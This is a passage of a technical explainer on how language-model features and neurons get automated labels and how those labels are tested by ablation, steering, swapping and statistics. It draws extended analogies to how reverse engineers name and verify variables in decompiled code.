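The explainer receives instructions along with the list. *DLM-Scope* (2026) prints a typical set, under which the explainer must "summarize in a single sentence" what the neuron activates on. The sentence should cover most or all of the marked words without being too specific. For feature 20817, the answer might be "words for the end of a permitted period".

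Current pipelines differ in the details. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) sort documents into groups by how strongly they activate a feature, including one that doesn't activate it at all. They centre each excerpt on its most active token, mark every token whose activation is above 10% of the feature's maximum, and limit the label to 20 words.

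### From 307,200 neurons to millions of features

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), introduced the procedure. They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, using the five excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 when GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations from the label alone. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-labeled neurons were not very interesting.

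Neurons are hard to label partly because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers soon applied the procedure to dictionary features instead, and Paulo and colleagues built an open pipeline that can label millions of them. They tested the labels by having a judge use only a feature's label to pick out the passages that activate it. The judge's median accuracy was 74% for the large Gemma dictionary and 59% for Gemma's neurons, even though the researchers had made the neurons sparser by counting only the 32 most active at each token. Accuracy with random labels was 51%.

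Labels have also become cheap. In July 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels alone at $200 per million features. Scoring labels can cost more than writing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which used the same pipeline on 540 features, writing the labels cost about $5 and scoring them about $45.

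### How the choice of passages changes the label

Suppose the sample also contains these weaker activations of feature 20817:

| Passage | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| The museum *closes* at five on Sundays. | 4.1 |
| He is in the *last* year of his sentence. | 2.6 |
| She had *finished* the soup before we sat down. | 0.8 |

An explainer given the four strongest passages would probably write "deadlines and expiry dates". If it also received the museum and prison passages, it might write "the end of a fixed period", which covers more of what activates the feature. If the soup passage were added, it might write the broader "words about time", which would also fit "yesterday" and "slowly".

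Paulo and colleagues found that showing the explainer passages from the whole range of activations, instead of only the top passages, improved the labels for some features and worsened them for others. For one feature, the explainer used the top passages to write a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. With passages from the whole range, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the judge's accuracy rose from 74% to 93%. For another feature, the explainer used the top passages to write a label about food and leftovers, with an accuracy of 89%. With passages from the whole range, it wrote a vague sentence about words near prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than guessing.

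Over a test set of more than 500 features, median accuracy was 74% with passages from the whole range and 72% with top passages only. The choice of method therefore matters little to a researcher who wants an overall picture of a dictionary, but the label for any one feature may be badly wrong.

Even the small average advantage depends on the test. Paulo and colleagues drew their test passages evenly from ten levels of activation, which favours labels written from a similar spread. But *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that including weaker activations lowered the scores in the OpenAI study. Researchers usually computed scores of that kind on a mixture of top passages and random ones, where weak activations have little effect on the result. The two findings are compatible if labels score best on test passages chosen in a similar way to the passages they were written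 from.

*Neuropsychology of AI* (2024) argues that OpenAI's selection may have identified only a "very limited subcategory" of what each neuron responds to. The paper instead uses the 100 tokens with the highest average activation for each neuron, but concedes that averages are less sensitive to context.

The random choice of passages also affects which features score best. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random draw from the same collection, and the ten best-scoring features changed almost completely. On three of the four scores used, the overlap between draws was close to what chance would produce, or lower. The labels remained similar according to automatic measures of meaning, so a researcher who compared only the labels would have missed the change.

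### Missing context and doubtful patterns

The excerpts in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline are 32 tokens long, or roughly 25 words, which is too short for some features. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Suppose such a neuron is active on "the", forty words after the spelling "colour". The excerpt would include "the" but not "colour", and the explainer might reasonably label the neuron "definite articles". Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer contexts and left them for future work.

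An excerpt can also include too much. These models process text from left to right, so words after the marked token can't have affected the feature's activation there. In the fourth passage, feature 20817 was active at "timed", before the model had reached "out" or "Please log in again". An explainer that labels the feature "login messages" is relying on those later words.

Explainers also tend to find a theme whether or not there is one, and their prompts encourage this. In *DLM-Scope*, the explainer must write one sentence that covers most or all of the marked words. Paulo and colleagues let the explainer leave out uninformative examples and tell it not to list several possible interpretations. Neither prompt includes "no clear pattern" as a possible answer.

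Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, shows an explainer's reasoning for a feature whose top passages were about medical research, a zip archive, a sports shooting event and a person's name. The explainer suggested that the common thread was introductory tokens or abbreviations and what commonly follows them, a description that fits something in almost any text.

The evidence was much better in another Neuronpedia example. The feature's strongest tokens included pieces of Welsh and Gaelic words, its direction promoted words such as "Gael" and "Ireland", and the passages mentioned Breton and Irish. The explainer's suggestion, Celtic languages and cultures, was therefore sensible. But one of the texts contained the Isle of Man's motto, which is in Latin, and the explainer linked it to the others by citing the island's Celtic ties. That may be the right explanation, but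 a model with so much general knowledge can connect almost any two passages.

OpenAI also warned that a neuron might represent a concept that people have no word for. The explainer would then have to use the closest familiar concept, and the label might seem clear even though it was only approximate.

### Agents that test and revise their labels

Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey classes a label supported only by selected activating passages as weak evidence, and as stronger evidence if it also survives counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. In a much easier test, EleutherAI gave a language model each label and asked for ten sentences that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of labels, the sentences didn't activate it.

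EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. New sentences can show which mistake the explainer has made, even when the passages already collected do not.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to a label, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the label, which raised the scores. MAIA, a 2024 system for image networks, gives a language model tools to generate and edit images so it can design its own experiments on a neuron.

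*SAGE* (2025) applies the idea to dictionary features and gives language models four roles. An explainer proposes several labels from the top passages, and a designer writes a new text to test them. An analyzer examines the feature's activations on that text. A reviewer then accepts, rejects or refines the labels, and the process repeats until the reviewer accepts one. For feature 20817, the designer might write "The film ended and we walked home". If the feature stayed inactive, that would be evidence for "deadlines" over "endings".

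*NeuronScope* (2026) handles polysemantic neurons by dividing each neuron's activating passages into groups and labeling each group separately. The explainer no longer has to find one theme that fits all the passages, but it can still label a group with a theme its passages don't share.

Agents can correct labels that are too broad or too narrow because they can test sentences beyond the top passages. But they only test the alternatives they think of. For the neuron that responds to Commonwealth English, an agent that starts with the label "definite articles" might test "a" and "an" for many rounds and never vary the spelling.

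### Labels written from a direction alone

*SAEVerbalizer* uses no passages when it writes a label. Its main version starts from Gemma 3 27B, a language model with a dictionary of about 262,000 features for its layer 16. The prompt is the same for every feature. It tells the model to expect an intervention in its internal states and ends with "The target concept is:". As the model processes the prompt, the system adds the feature's direction to the residual stream after layer 16, at each of the last four tokens:

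$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations at one token, $\hat{v}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the four activation vectors. With $\alpha$ set to 0.2, if the average length is 50, the system adds a vector of length 10, whichever feature it is labeling. The later layers process the altered activations, and the model writes at most 15 tokens.

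Gemma can't do this without training, so the researchers fine-tuned the layers that follow the injection, using pairs of directions and labels. They left the earlier layers unchanged so that the dictionary's directions would still apply. They then had the model label features that weren't in the training data, and another language model judged whether each new label agreed with an existing label for the same feature. The table shows the percentage of labels that agreed.

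| Training pairs | Features with good existing labels | Features that met a stricter standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 49.2 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 |

The trained model also worked on a smaller dictionary for the same layer, whose features it had never seen, and 64.4% and 65.9% of its labels agreed. To label features from the 1B version of Gemma, the researchers fitted a linear translation between the two models' coordinates. Agreement was then about as low as for a system trained on the small model itself, at 18.2% and 17.6%.

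In one test, the researchers injected two directions that separately produced the labels "exhaustion and fatigue" and "deadlines and timeframes". When injected together, the directions produced "deadlines and exhaustion". This is a selected example, but it suggests that the model can express the content of a direction rather than just recall a stored label for it.

The judge was lenient, counting two labels as agreeing if one was a subset of the other or if they had a strong direct association, so "time limits" would probably have passed for "deadlines". The figures also come from a single training run of each version. *SAEVerbalizer* warns that agreement with an existing label doesn't show that the new one is correct.

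### What the training labels are

VarBERT learned from names that programmers had chosen, but nobody has a comparable set of labels for features. An ordinary explainer works from instructions and perhaps a few worked examples, without special training in labeling. SAEVerbalizer does need training, and it was trained on labels from Neuronpedia that explainers had written from top passages.

These labels were poor. The developers examined 200 random features from layer 31 of the 27B model by hand. For 155 of them, the top passages showed no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate label.

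The developers filtered the training set with another language model, Qwen3-30B, which kept a pair only if the marked words had a consistent role, the label was specific, and the label matched at least seven of eight passages. The developers then checked 50 of the remaining pairs and found them generally sound.

But the filter compares each label with top passages, the same kind of evidence the explainer used to write it. If Neuronpedia labels a feature "deadlines" and the feature is also weakly active on museum closing times, the pair can still pass, and SAEVerbalizer would then learn to write "deadlines" for that direction. Its training still rewards it for reproducing descriptions of top passages, although its input is a direction rather than passages and its developers present it as a way to avoid superficial explanations based on what passages have in common.

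There are some signs that SAEVerbalizer learns more than this. One feature was always most active on the word "forever". Neuronpedia described it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer wrote "forever". For another feature, active on "gu" at the start of words such as "guarana" and "gucci", SAEVerbalizer wrote "gu- prefix". Its developers picked these examples to illustrate differences, so these examples don't show how often its labels are better. The main tests covered only features that had passed the filter, so they don't show what SAEVerbalizer writes for features without a coherent pattern, which made up more than three-quarters of the hand-checked sample.

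VarBERT was trained on names written by programmers who knew what each variable was for, though they sometimes chose vague names such as `buffer`. Neuronpedia's labels are language models' guesses about what each feature represents. SAEExplainer, a similar system from 2026, adds preference training, as GenNm does, but uses activations to guide it. Activations show what a feature responded to, so they can be used to test which label better predicts its behaviour, but they can't supply the right label if the model never generates it.

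## Testing a name with cross-references, debuggers and interventions

Working reverse engineers tend to treat a new name as a guess, whether it came from a signature match, an inferred type, a trained model or a hunch. They keep it only if they try to prove it wrong and fail. By this standard, VarBERT's `len` for a variable and an explainer's "deadlines and expiry dates" for a neural network feature are both guesses until someone tests them.

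In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) studied how 16 experienced reverse engineers work. Each participant chose a program they had recently analysed and repeated the analysis. Most began with an overview, and 15 listed the program's text strings and its calls to system functions. They then scanned the parts that looked promising, formed guesses and ran small experiments to test them. They used the results to refine their guesses, then scanned again.

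Thirteen participants ran the code under chosen conditions, and 12 used a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so an analyst can inspect and change its memory. Five altered the program itself, including one who patched a malware sample's check for debuggers so that it always reported none. Another participant suspected an encryption routine was Blowfish, a published cipher, so he ran the malware and an open-source implementation of Blowfish on a file of zeros and compared the results. These counts are minimums, because participants may use methods they didn't mention.

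Fourteen participants renamed variables as they worked. Renaming makes the rest of the code easier to read, but it hides how sure the analyst was, since a guess looks the same in the listing as a tested name. *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) reports that the experienced reverse engineers interviewed have difficulty managing their hypotheses.

In a call with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, the reverse engineering expert Itay Yona described a similar way of working. According to Nanda's published notes, *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, expert reverse engineers don't try to be rigorous about everything. They start with strong expectations and look for the few facts that would narrow them down, especially inputs for which two guesses predict different results.

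Yona's examples show how weak clues add up. If the code that reads images calls an unknown block, that block could be doing many things. If it also does a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is rare elsewhere, it is very likely decompressing the image. In another example, an analyst wants to find where Photoshop checks its serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up, so the analyst sets a breakpoint, an instruction to pause, at every call that creates a pop-up. The analyst then enters a wrong number, sees which breakpoint stops the program, and follows the chain of calls back to the check.

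### A name that fits every known caller

Suppose an analyst hasn't read the body of `sub_401136` and starts with its cross-references. The disassembler lists three calls:

```c
n_lines  = sub_401136(text, text_len, 10);
n_rows   = sub_401136(csv, csv_len, 10);
n_events = sub_401136(log, log_len, 10);
```

The number 10 (0x0A in hexadecimal) is the code for a newline. All three callers pass it and use the result as a number of lines, so the analyst names the function `count_newlines`. Watching the program run would seem to confirm the name, because the function would return the number of newlines in every one of a thousand ordinary calls.

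But `count_byte` would have returned the same numbers. If $E$ is the set of results the analyst has seen, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{newlines}\mid E)}{P(\text{any byte}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{newlines})}{P(\text{any byte})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{newlines})}{P(E\mid \text{any byte})}$$

Both explanations predict every result with certainty, so the last fraction is 1 and a thousand calls do not change the odds. The analyst needs a call for which the two explanations predict different results.

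| Buffer | Third argument | Result if it counts newlines | Result if it counts the given byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two lines of text, each ending in a newline | 0x0A (newline) | 2 | 2 |
| "a,b,c" and a newline | 0x2C (comma) | 1 | 2 |
| "banana" | 0x61 (the letter "a") | 0 | 3 |

An analyst can use a debugger to test whether a function named `count_newlines` counts only newlines. The analyst pauses the program at address 401136, puts "banana" in the buffer, sets the length to 6 and changes the third argument to 0x61, the ASCII code for "a". The function returns 3, the number of times "a" appears in "banana", so the name is wrong.

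A fourth caller could also show that the name is wrong. Lists of cross-references are often incomplete because a program can also call a function through an address stored in memory, and the disassembler may not be able to tell which function is at that address. If such a call passes a comma, an analyst who trusts the name `count_newlines` will probably mistake the call for a bug.

The quickest test is to read the body, which compares each byte with `a3` and doesn't contain the number 10. The result could have been different after heavier optimization, because some compilers build a constant into the function and drop the argument when every caller passes the same value. `count_newlines` would then be an accurate name for the compiled code, even though the programmer wrote `count_byte`.

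Labels based only on observed activations can fail in the same way. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined a neuron in GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 had labeled "days of the week". The neuron was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and the days it missed were ones without "on". The label fits passages about things that happen on Wednesday, much as `count_newlines` fits calls that pass 0x0A, but "on Google" shows that the label is wrong, as a previously unseen caller can for a function name. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, raise a similar worry that features selected because they are more active on reasoning than on other text may be responding to surface cues that often accompany reasoning.

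Researchers can test the neuron's label by trying new sentences, as the labeling agents do, or by changing the network's activations while it runs. The neuron has no short function body that they could search for a comparison with `a3`.

### Ablation, steering and swapping

The usual edits to a dictionary feature all have the same form. If the feature has direction $d$ and activation $c$ at some token, and the researcher wants the activation to be $c'$ instead, the residual stream $h$ becomes

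$$h' = h + (c' - c)\,d$$

For feature 20817 at the word "expires", $c$ is 9.2, so switching the feature off means subtracting $9.2\,d$ from $h$. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that replacing $h$ with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction instead would also remove everything the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect would mix the two changes.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution. If feature 20817 represents expiry and the model uses it, ablating it should make "expired" less likely after "Your passport has" and have little effect on a cake recipe. But "expired" might also become less likely because the edit disrupted the model in general. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) controls for this by also ablating random features of similar strength from the same dictionary. In its tests, ablating features tied to a single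 token significantly lowered that token's logit in all eight combinations of model and dictionary.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the order of the network's layers as a control. Its intervention in GPT-2 small can affect ten attention heads of a known circuit in layers 10 and 11, but not the circuit's ten heads in layer 8 and earlier, which run before the intervention. Any apparent effect on the earlier heads would point to an error in the experiment.

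The result can also depend on the replacement value. In the informal post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, setting an attention head's output to zero cut a feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the output with its average raised the activation by 7%. Only the first result suggests that the head drives the feature, and the later layers may never normally receive an output of zero. The percentages come from a single run, but the disagreement appeared with all three dictionaries trained for the post.

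An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret, because another component may do the same job. A reverse engineer who disables one of two password checks faces the same problem, since the program still rejects the wrong password. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* found this kind of redundancy in the LlamaScope family of dictionaries.

A null result can still rule out a simple explanation. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small fails a test of who receives what in an average of 85.2% of prompts where the object is keys. The model also has a feature for cryptographic keys, so one possible explanation is that it confuses the two meanings. Ablating the feature in 45 of these prompts did not change the outcome. The paper concludes that this feature alone doesn't cause the failures, but leaves open that several features together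 do.

**Steering** holds a feature at a chosen value, usually a high one. If the label is right, the model should start writing about deadlines. But as with TokenChange, the model may be responding in a way it never does on its own. Similarly, an analyst can use a debugger to make a program jump straight to a function that deletes files, but this doesn't show that the program ever calls that function.

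**Swapping** takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a researcher tests a neuron labeled "years" by recording its value while the model processes "The year after 2000 is", then inserting that value while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. This is a stricter test than checking whether some logit drops, because general damage to the model could also lower a logit but would rarely produce exactly 2001.

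Even a successful swap may work through one of the unused routes that Lamsiyah and colleagues warn about. Their counterexample, from a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues, can be illustrated with a model that has two activations, $x$ and $y$. Suppose $x$ is 1 in sentences about deadlines and 0 elsewhere, but the later layers ignore it. On normal text $y$ is always 0, but if it were nonzero, the later layers would add $3y$ to the logit of "expired". The researcher tests the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which lies halfway between the $x$ and $y$ axes. Swapping that part of the activations from a deadline sentence, (1, 0), into another sentence, (0, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5). This activates $y$, which the model never uses on its own, and raises the logit of "expired" by 1.5. The researcher could mistake this rise for evidence that the direction carries the model's knowledge of deadlines.

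### Labels for GPT-2 XL neurons under test

Huang and colleagues first used observation to test the neuron labels that GPT-4 had written for OpenAI. They counted about 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's evaluation, more than OpenAI had reported, and sampled 300 of them.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each one in a sentence. The neuron was active on 64% of these. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covers them. Even these top-scoring labels covered only 50% of the tokens. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with neurons at random, so the labels do contain real information.

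One neuron was labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" but was just as active on words such as "major" and "enormous". Of 100 labels with this type of error, at least six belonged to neurons that also responded to the opposite of the label.

Huang and colleagues also explain how a wrong label can get a high score. OpenAI had scored labels on ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if at least one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that happening is $1-(1-0.001)^5$, or about 0.5%. Otherwise the label gets a perfect score. The name `count_newlines` would also pass if the analyst checked it only against ordinary calls.

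For the intervention test, the researchers chose six common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together account for 27% of all the labels. They wrote two tasks for each concept that GPT-2 XL could solve. For each task, they swapped activations between the two prompts in each of 256 pairs and counted how often the answer changed as expected. They compared the results of selecting neurons by how well their labels matched the concept, by how closely their activations followed the concept's words, and at random.

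Neurons selected by their labels did about as well as random ones. The exception was numbers, where selecting by label beat chance but did far worse than selecting by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

These results count against using such labels to decide which neurons to edit. They are weaker evidence that the labels are false, because a neuron could respond only to years and the model could still get the year from hundreds of other neurons when that one is changed. The labels also describe neurons in an old model, and dictionary features may do better.

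### When a feature's association and its effect differ

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) examines the same gap for dictionary features. Researchers often find features by association, for instance by selecting those whose activations rise and fall with the model's confidence in an answer. They then ablate or steer these features and expect an effect.

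Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an association method ranked first hardly changes that probability, but ablating the one it ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

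They prove that observations alone can't generally determine the effect of an intervention. Their simplest case has two activations that are always equal and an output that depends only on the second. The first is perfectly associated with the output, but changing it doesn't affect the output. Ordinary text wouldn't reveal this, because the two activations never differ on it. For the same reason, `count_newlines` and `count_byte` were indistinguishable while every caller passed 0x0A.

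Researchers with access to the model's weights have another source of information, the gradient. It gives the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in each activation. Multiplying it by the planned edit and averaging over prompts gives what Guo and colleagues call the attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the activations, $F$ is the output and $\Delta$ is the edit. If the gradient is (0.2, −0.1) and an edit changes the two activations by −3 and +1, the predicted change in the output is −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7.

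Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with one from a linear regression of the output on a feature's activation. They used four models with one dictionary each, and tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases and the regression in 17% to 35%. The regression scored below the 50% expected from random guessing partly because predictions of no change counted as wrong. The regression used only the last token of each prompt, so it predicted no change for features that were active only at earlier tokens.

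Features selected by attribution also had larger effects on new prompts than features selected by correlation or regression. In three of the four models, attribution did better on average than the method that had ranked the Turkish features. The gradient predicts effects reliably only for moderate edits. When the researchers steered features at five times their highest observed activation, most of the effects differed from the prediction by more than half.

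A large effect doesn't make a label true, since a feature can strongly influence "Turkish" even if its description is wrong. Guo and colleagues still see association as a good way to find candidates. Huang and colleagues' experiment supports this, because the neurons most closely associated with a concept's words had large effects when swapped in groups.

### How many tests are enough

Researchers who test thousands of features will find some that pass by luck. They also tend to check results as they come in and stop when the results seem convincing, which makes lucky passes more common. Khera's 2026 workshop poster, *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, uses a method that remains valid no matter when the researcher stops.

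The method bets repeatedly against the hypothesis that a feature doesn't matter. In a simplified version, the researcher starts with a score of 1 and ablates both the feature and a random control on each prompt. The researcher multiplies the score by 1.5 if ablating the feature does more harm, and by 0.5 otherwise. If the feature is no more important than the control, the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected score then stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight wins in a row raise the score to 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, which would be enough to reject the hypothesis for a single feature.

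A feature needs a higher score to pass when many features are tested. Khera tested 89 features of GPT-2 small on the task of identifying who receives something. To keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features below 5%, the standard rule accepts six of the 89 only if each scores at least 89 / (6 × 0.05), or about 297. Six features passed, and five of them already had published interpretations that fit the task.

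A method called knockoffs found none on the same data. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) had proposed it for selecting features without interventions. This result may understate what knockoffs can find, because Khera's version assumed that activations follow a bell curve, but dictionary features are inactive most of the time. The 83 features that failed the ablation test may still be relevant, because the test can miss a feature when other parts of the model compensate for its removal.

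Statistical guarantees of this kind apply only to the inputs and edits that the researcher chose. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore requires researchers to state both in advance, and shows that results can depend on the choice of edits. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) also recommends that they register a prediction before generating the test data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses one part of the data to choose each feature's concept and another to test it. An analyst who checks the name `count_newlines` only against the three calls that suggested it has not tested it on separate data.

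### Repeating a run and reading all the code

Experiments are easier on a network than on most programs. A researcher can change any activation by any amount, and unedited runs on the same text give the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. One gradient calculation estimates the effect of ablating each feature in a layer on that text. Reverse engineers often have to work much harder to run a program once. Malware may behave differently when it detects a debugger. One participant in Votipka and colleagues' study mostly read the code of a cheap camera's software because setting up an emulator would have taken too long.

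Reading the code can settle questions about a program that no number of runs could. For `count_byte`, the analyst can check that after $i$ passes through the loop, `v3` equals the number of matches among the first $i$ bytes. This is true at the start, when both numbers are zero. Each pass examines one more byte and adds one to `v3` exactly when that byte matches, so the two numbers are still equal when the loop has covered all `a2` bytes. The argument holds for every buffer, length and target, provided that the decompiler's output is correct and nothing else changes the buffer while the loop runs.

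Another participant used this kind of reasoning to find out whether a program could read a piece of memory before writing to it. He followed the four paths through the function that was supposed to fill the memory. Two of them wrote to it, and the other two returned −1, which made the program exit, so no input could cause the bad read. This works only for small pieces of code, and Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this closely.

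Feature 20817 is too complicated for such an argument because its activation depends on all the earlier layers and potentially on every earlier token, so researchers have to rely on samples. If they test a label on 1,000 random passages and it never fails, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of similar passages. An exception as rare as "on Google" could easily be among the failures the test missed.

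## Whether the thing being named has a single meaning

A variable name can pass every test an analyst thinks of and still be wrong for half of a function, because the compiler may reuse the variable's register or stack slot for an unrelated value partway through. Compilers assign this storage according to what is free, regardless of what the values mean. Reverse engineers have good ways of handling this reuse. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem with polysemantic neurons, but it is much less clear that dictionary learning solves it.

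### One stack slot with two jobs

Processors have few registers, so compiled code keeps overwriting old values in them with new ones. Compilers reuse space on the stack, where a function keeps other local variables, in much the same way. According to *Options for Code Generation Conventions*, part of the manual for the widely used compiler GCC, a variable's stack space becomes available when its lifetime ends, and by default GCC can then give that space to another variable "whose live range does not overlap with it". A live range is the stretch of code over which a register or stack slot holds one particular value.

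This invented function opens a settings file, reads up to 512 bytes, and returns the number of bytes in use:

```c
int load_settings(const char *path, char *buf)
{
    {
        int fd;
        if (open_settings(path, &fd) != 0)
            return -1;
        read(fd, buf, 512);
        close(fd);
    }
    {
        int n_bytes;
        measure_settings(buf, &n_bytes);
        return n_bytes;
    }
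}
```

The file descriptor `fd` is finished before `n_bytes` begins, so the compiler can put both in the same four bytes. After stripping, a decompiler might show this:

```c
int __fastcall sub_401250(__int64 a1, __int64 a2)
{
  int v3;

  if ( sub_4011A0(a1, &v3) )
    return -1;
  read(v3, a2, 512);
  close(v3);
  sub_4011F0(a2, &v3);
  return v3;
}
```

If the analyst renames `v3` to `fd`, the function seems to return a file descriptor it has just closed, which looks like a bug. If the analyst chooses `n_bytes`, the function seems to close a byte count. A vague name such as `tmp` avoids both misreadings but doesn't tell the reader what the variable holds.

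This mistake can happen even when the evidence is good. The call to `close` shows that `v3` is a file descriptor at that line, and an analyst who pauses the program there will find a valid one. But a tool that then treats `v3` as a single variable will carry that type to the return value and on to every caller.

### Splitting variables and merging them again

The remedy is to name values rather than slots. In static single assignment form, which compilers and decompilers use internally, every assignment creates a new name. IDC's *Split Temporary Variable*, a short guide to tidying decompiled code, gives the example of a register, `eax`, that is set to 1 and later to 6. The first value becomes `eax1` and the second `eax2`, and each later use refers to one of these names.

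This produces far too many names for a reader. In `count_byte`, the variable `count` becomes four:

```
v3_1 = 0                  before the loop
v3_2 = φ(v3_1, v3_4)      at the start of each pass
v3_3 = v3_2 + 1           only on a match
v3_4 = φ(v3_2, v3_3)      at the end of each pass
```

The symbol φ means "whichever of these values belongs to the path the program took". All four values are the running count, so a decompiler has to merge them back into one variable.

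Ghidra builds each variable in its listings from such single-assignment pieces. The pieces' ranges should not overlap, because the variable would then hold two values at the same place in the code. Ghidra must merge some pieces, including those that a φ connects. It merges others speculatively to reduce the number of variables, for example by trying to merge variables of the same type, and gives up if their ranges overlap. A variable merged this way can still have two meanings. A loop counter and a later file descriptor, for example, are both integers and could end up as one variable. Ghidra's *Decompiler Window* describes speculative merging as not strictly necessary, and the analyst can undo it with a menu command.

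`sub_401250` is harder because it passes the address of `v3` to other functions. Hex-Rays' *hx_SplitVar* explains that the decompiler can usually separate the uses of an ordinary stack slot, but creates only one variable for a slot that code might also reach through a pointer. For all the decompiler knows, `sub_4011A0` saved the address and something will read the old descriptor through it later. An analyst who has read both called functions can rule this out and split the variable at the call to `sub_4011F0`, after which the listing ends properly:

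```c
  close(fd);
  sub_4011F0(a2, &n_bytes);
  return n_bytes;
```

The decompiler doesn't check the split. If the analyst put the split at the call to `read` instead, the next line would seem to close a variable that had never been set.

Some variables can't be cleanly split into one variable per meaning. In Hex-Rays' *Igor's tip of the week #79*, a slot holds a pointer to an object and then a tag that describes the object. A single call passes the pointer as its first argument and the slot's address, where the tag will go, as its second. The same page describes a pointer to either a 32-bit or a 64-bit file header, depending on a number the program has just checked. The pointer is in a register, and IDA couldn't split register variables at the time, so the analyst gives it a union, a type that allows both readings, and picks the right one in each branch.

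In Hex-Rays' *Igor’s Tip of the Week #176*, a function prompts the user for their age on one path and their height on the other, stores the answer in the same slot, and returns it. The slot has a clear meaning within each path, but at the return statement it could hold either value, so the most accurate name is something like `age_or_height`.

### Two features in one neuron

Under superposition, a network has fewer neurons than concepts, so some neurons must represent several, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out.

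Suppose a layer that allows negative values has two neurons, A and B. The layer represents deadlines with the direction (0.6, 0.8), so one unit of "deadline" adds 0.6 to A and 0.8 to B. It represents medicines with the direction (0.8, −0.6).

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tax deadline (deadlines at strength 2) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| A cough syrup (medicines at strength 1.5) | 1.2 | −0.9 |
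| The use-by date on a cough syrup (both) | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Neuron A has a value of 1.2 for both the tax deadline and the cough syrup, so neither "deadlines" nor "medicines" is a correct label. `v3` similarly has two meanings, but it holds only one value at a time, and the analyst can find the instruction that replaces the descriptor with the byte count. In the third row, both features contribute to neuron A at the same token, so there is no instruction where one meaning replaces the other.

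NeuronScope divides a neuron's activating passages into groups and labels each group, which comes closest to splitting by live range. It suits the first two rows of the table. For the third row, it would have to assign the passage to one group or create a third group for the mixture.

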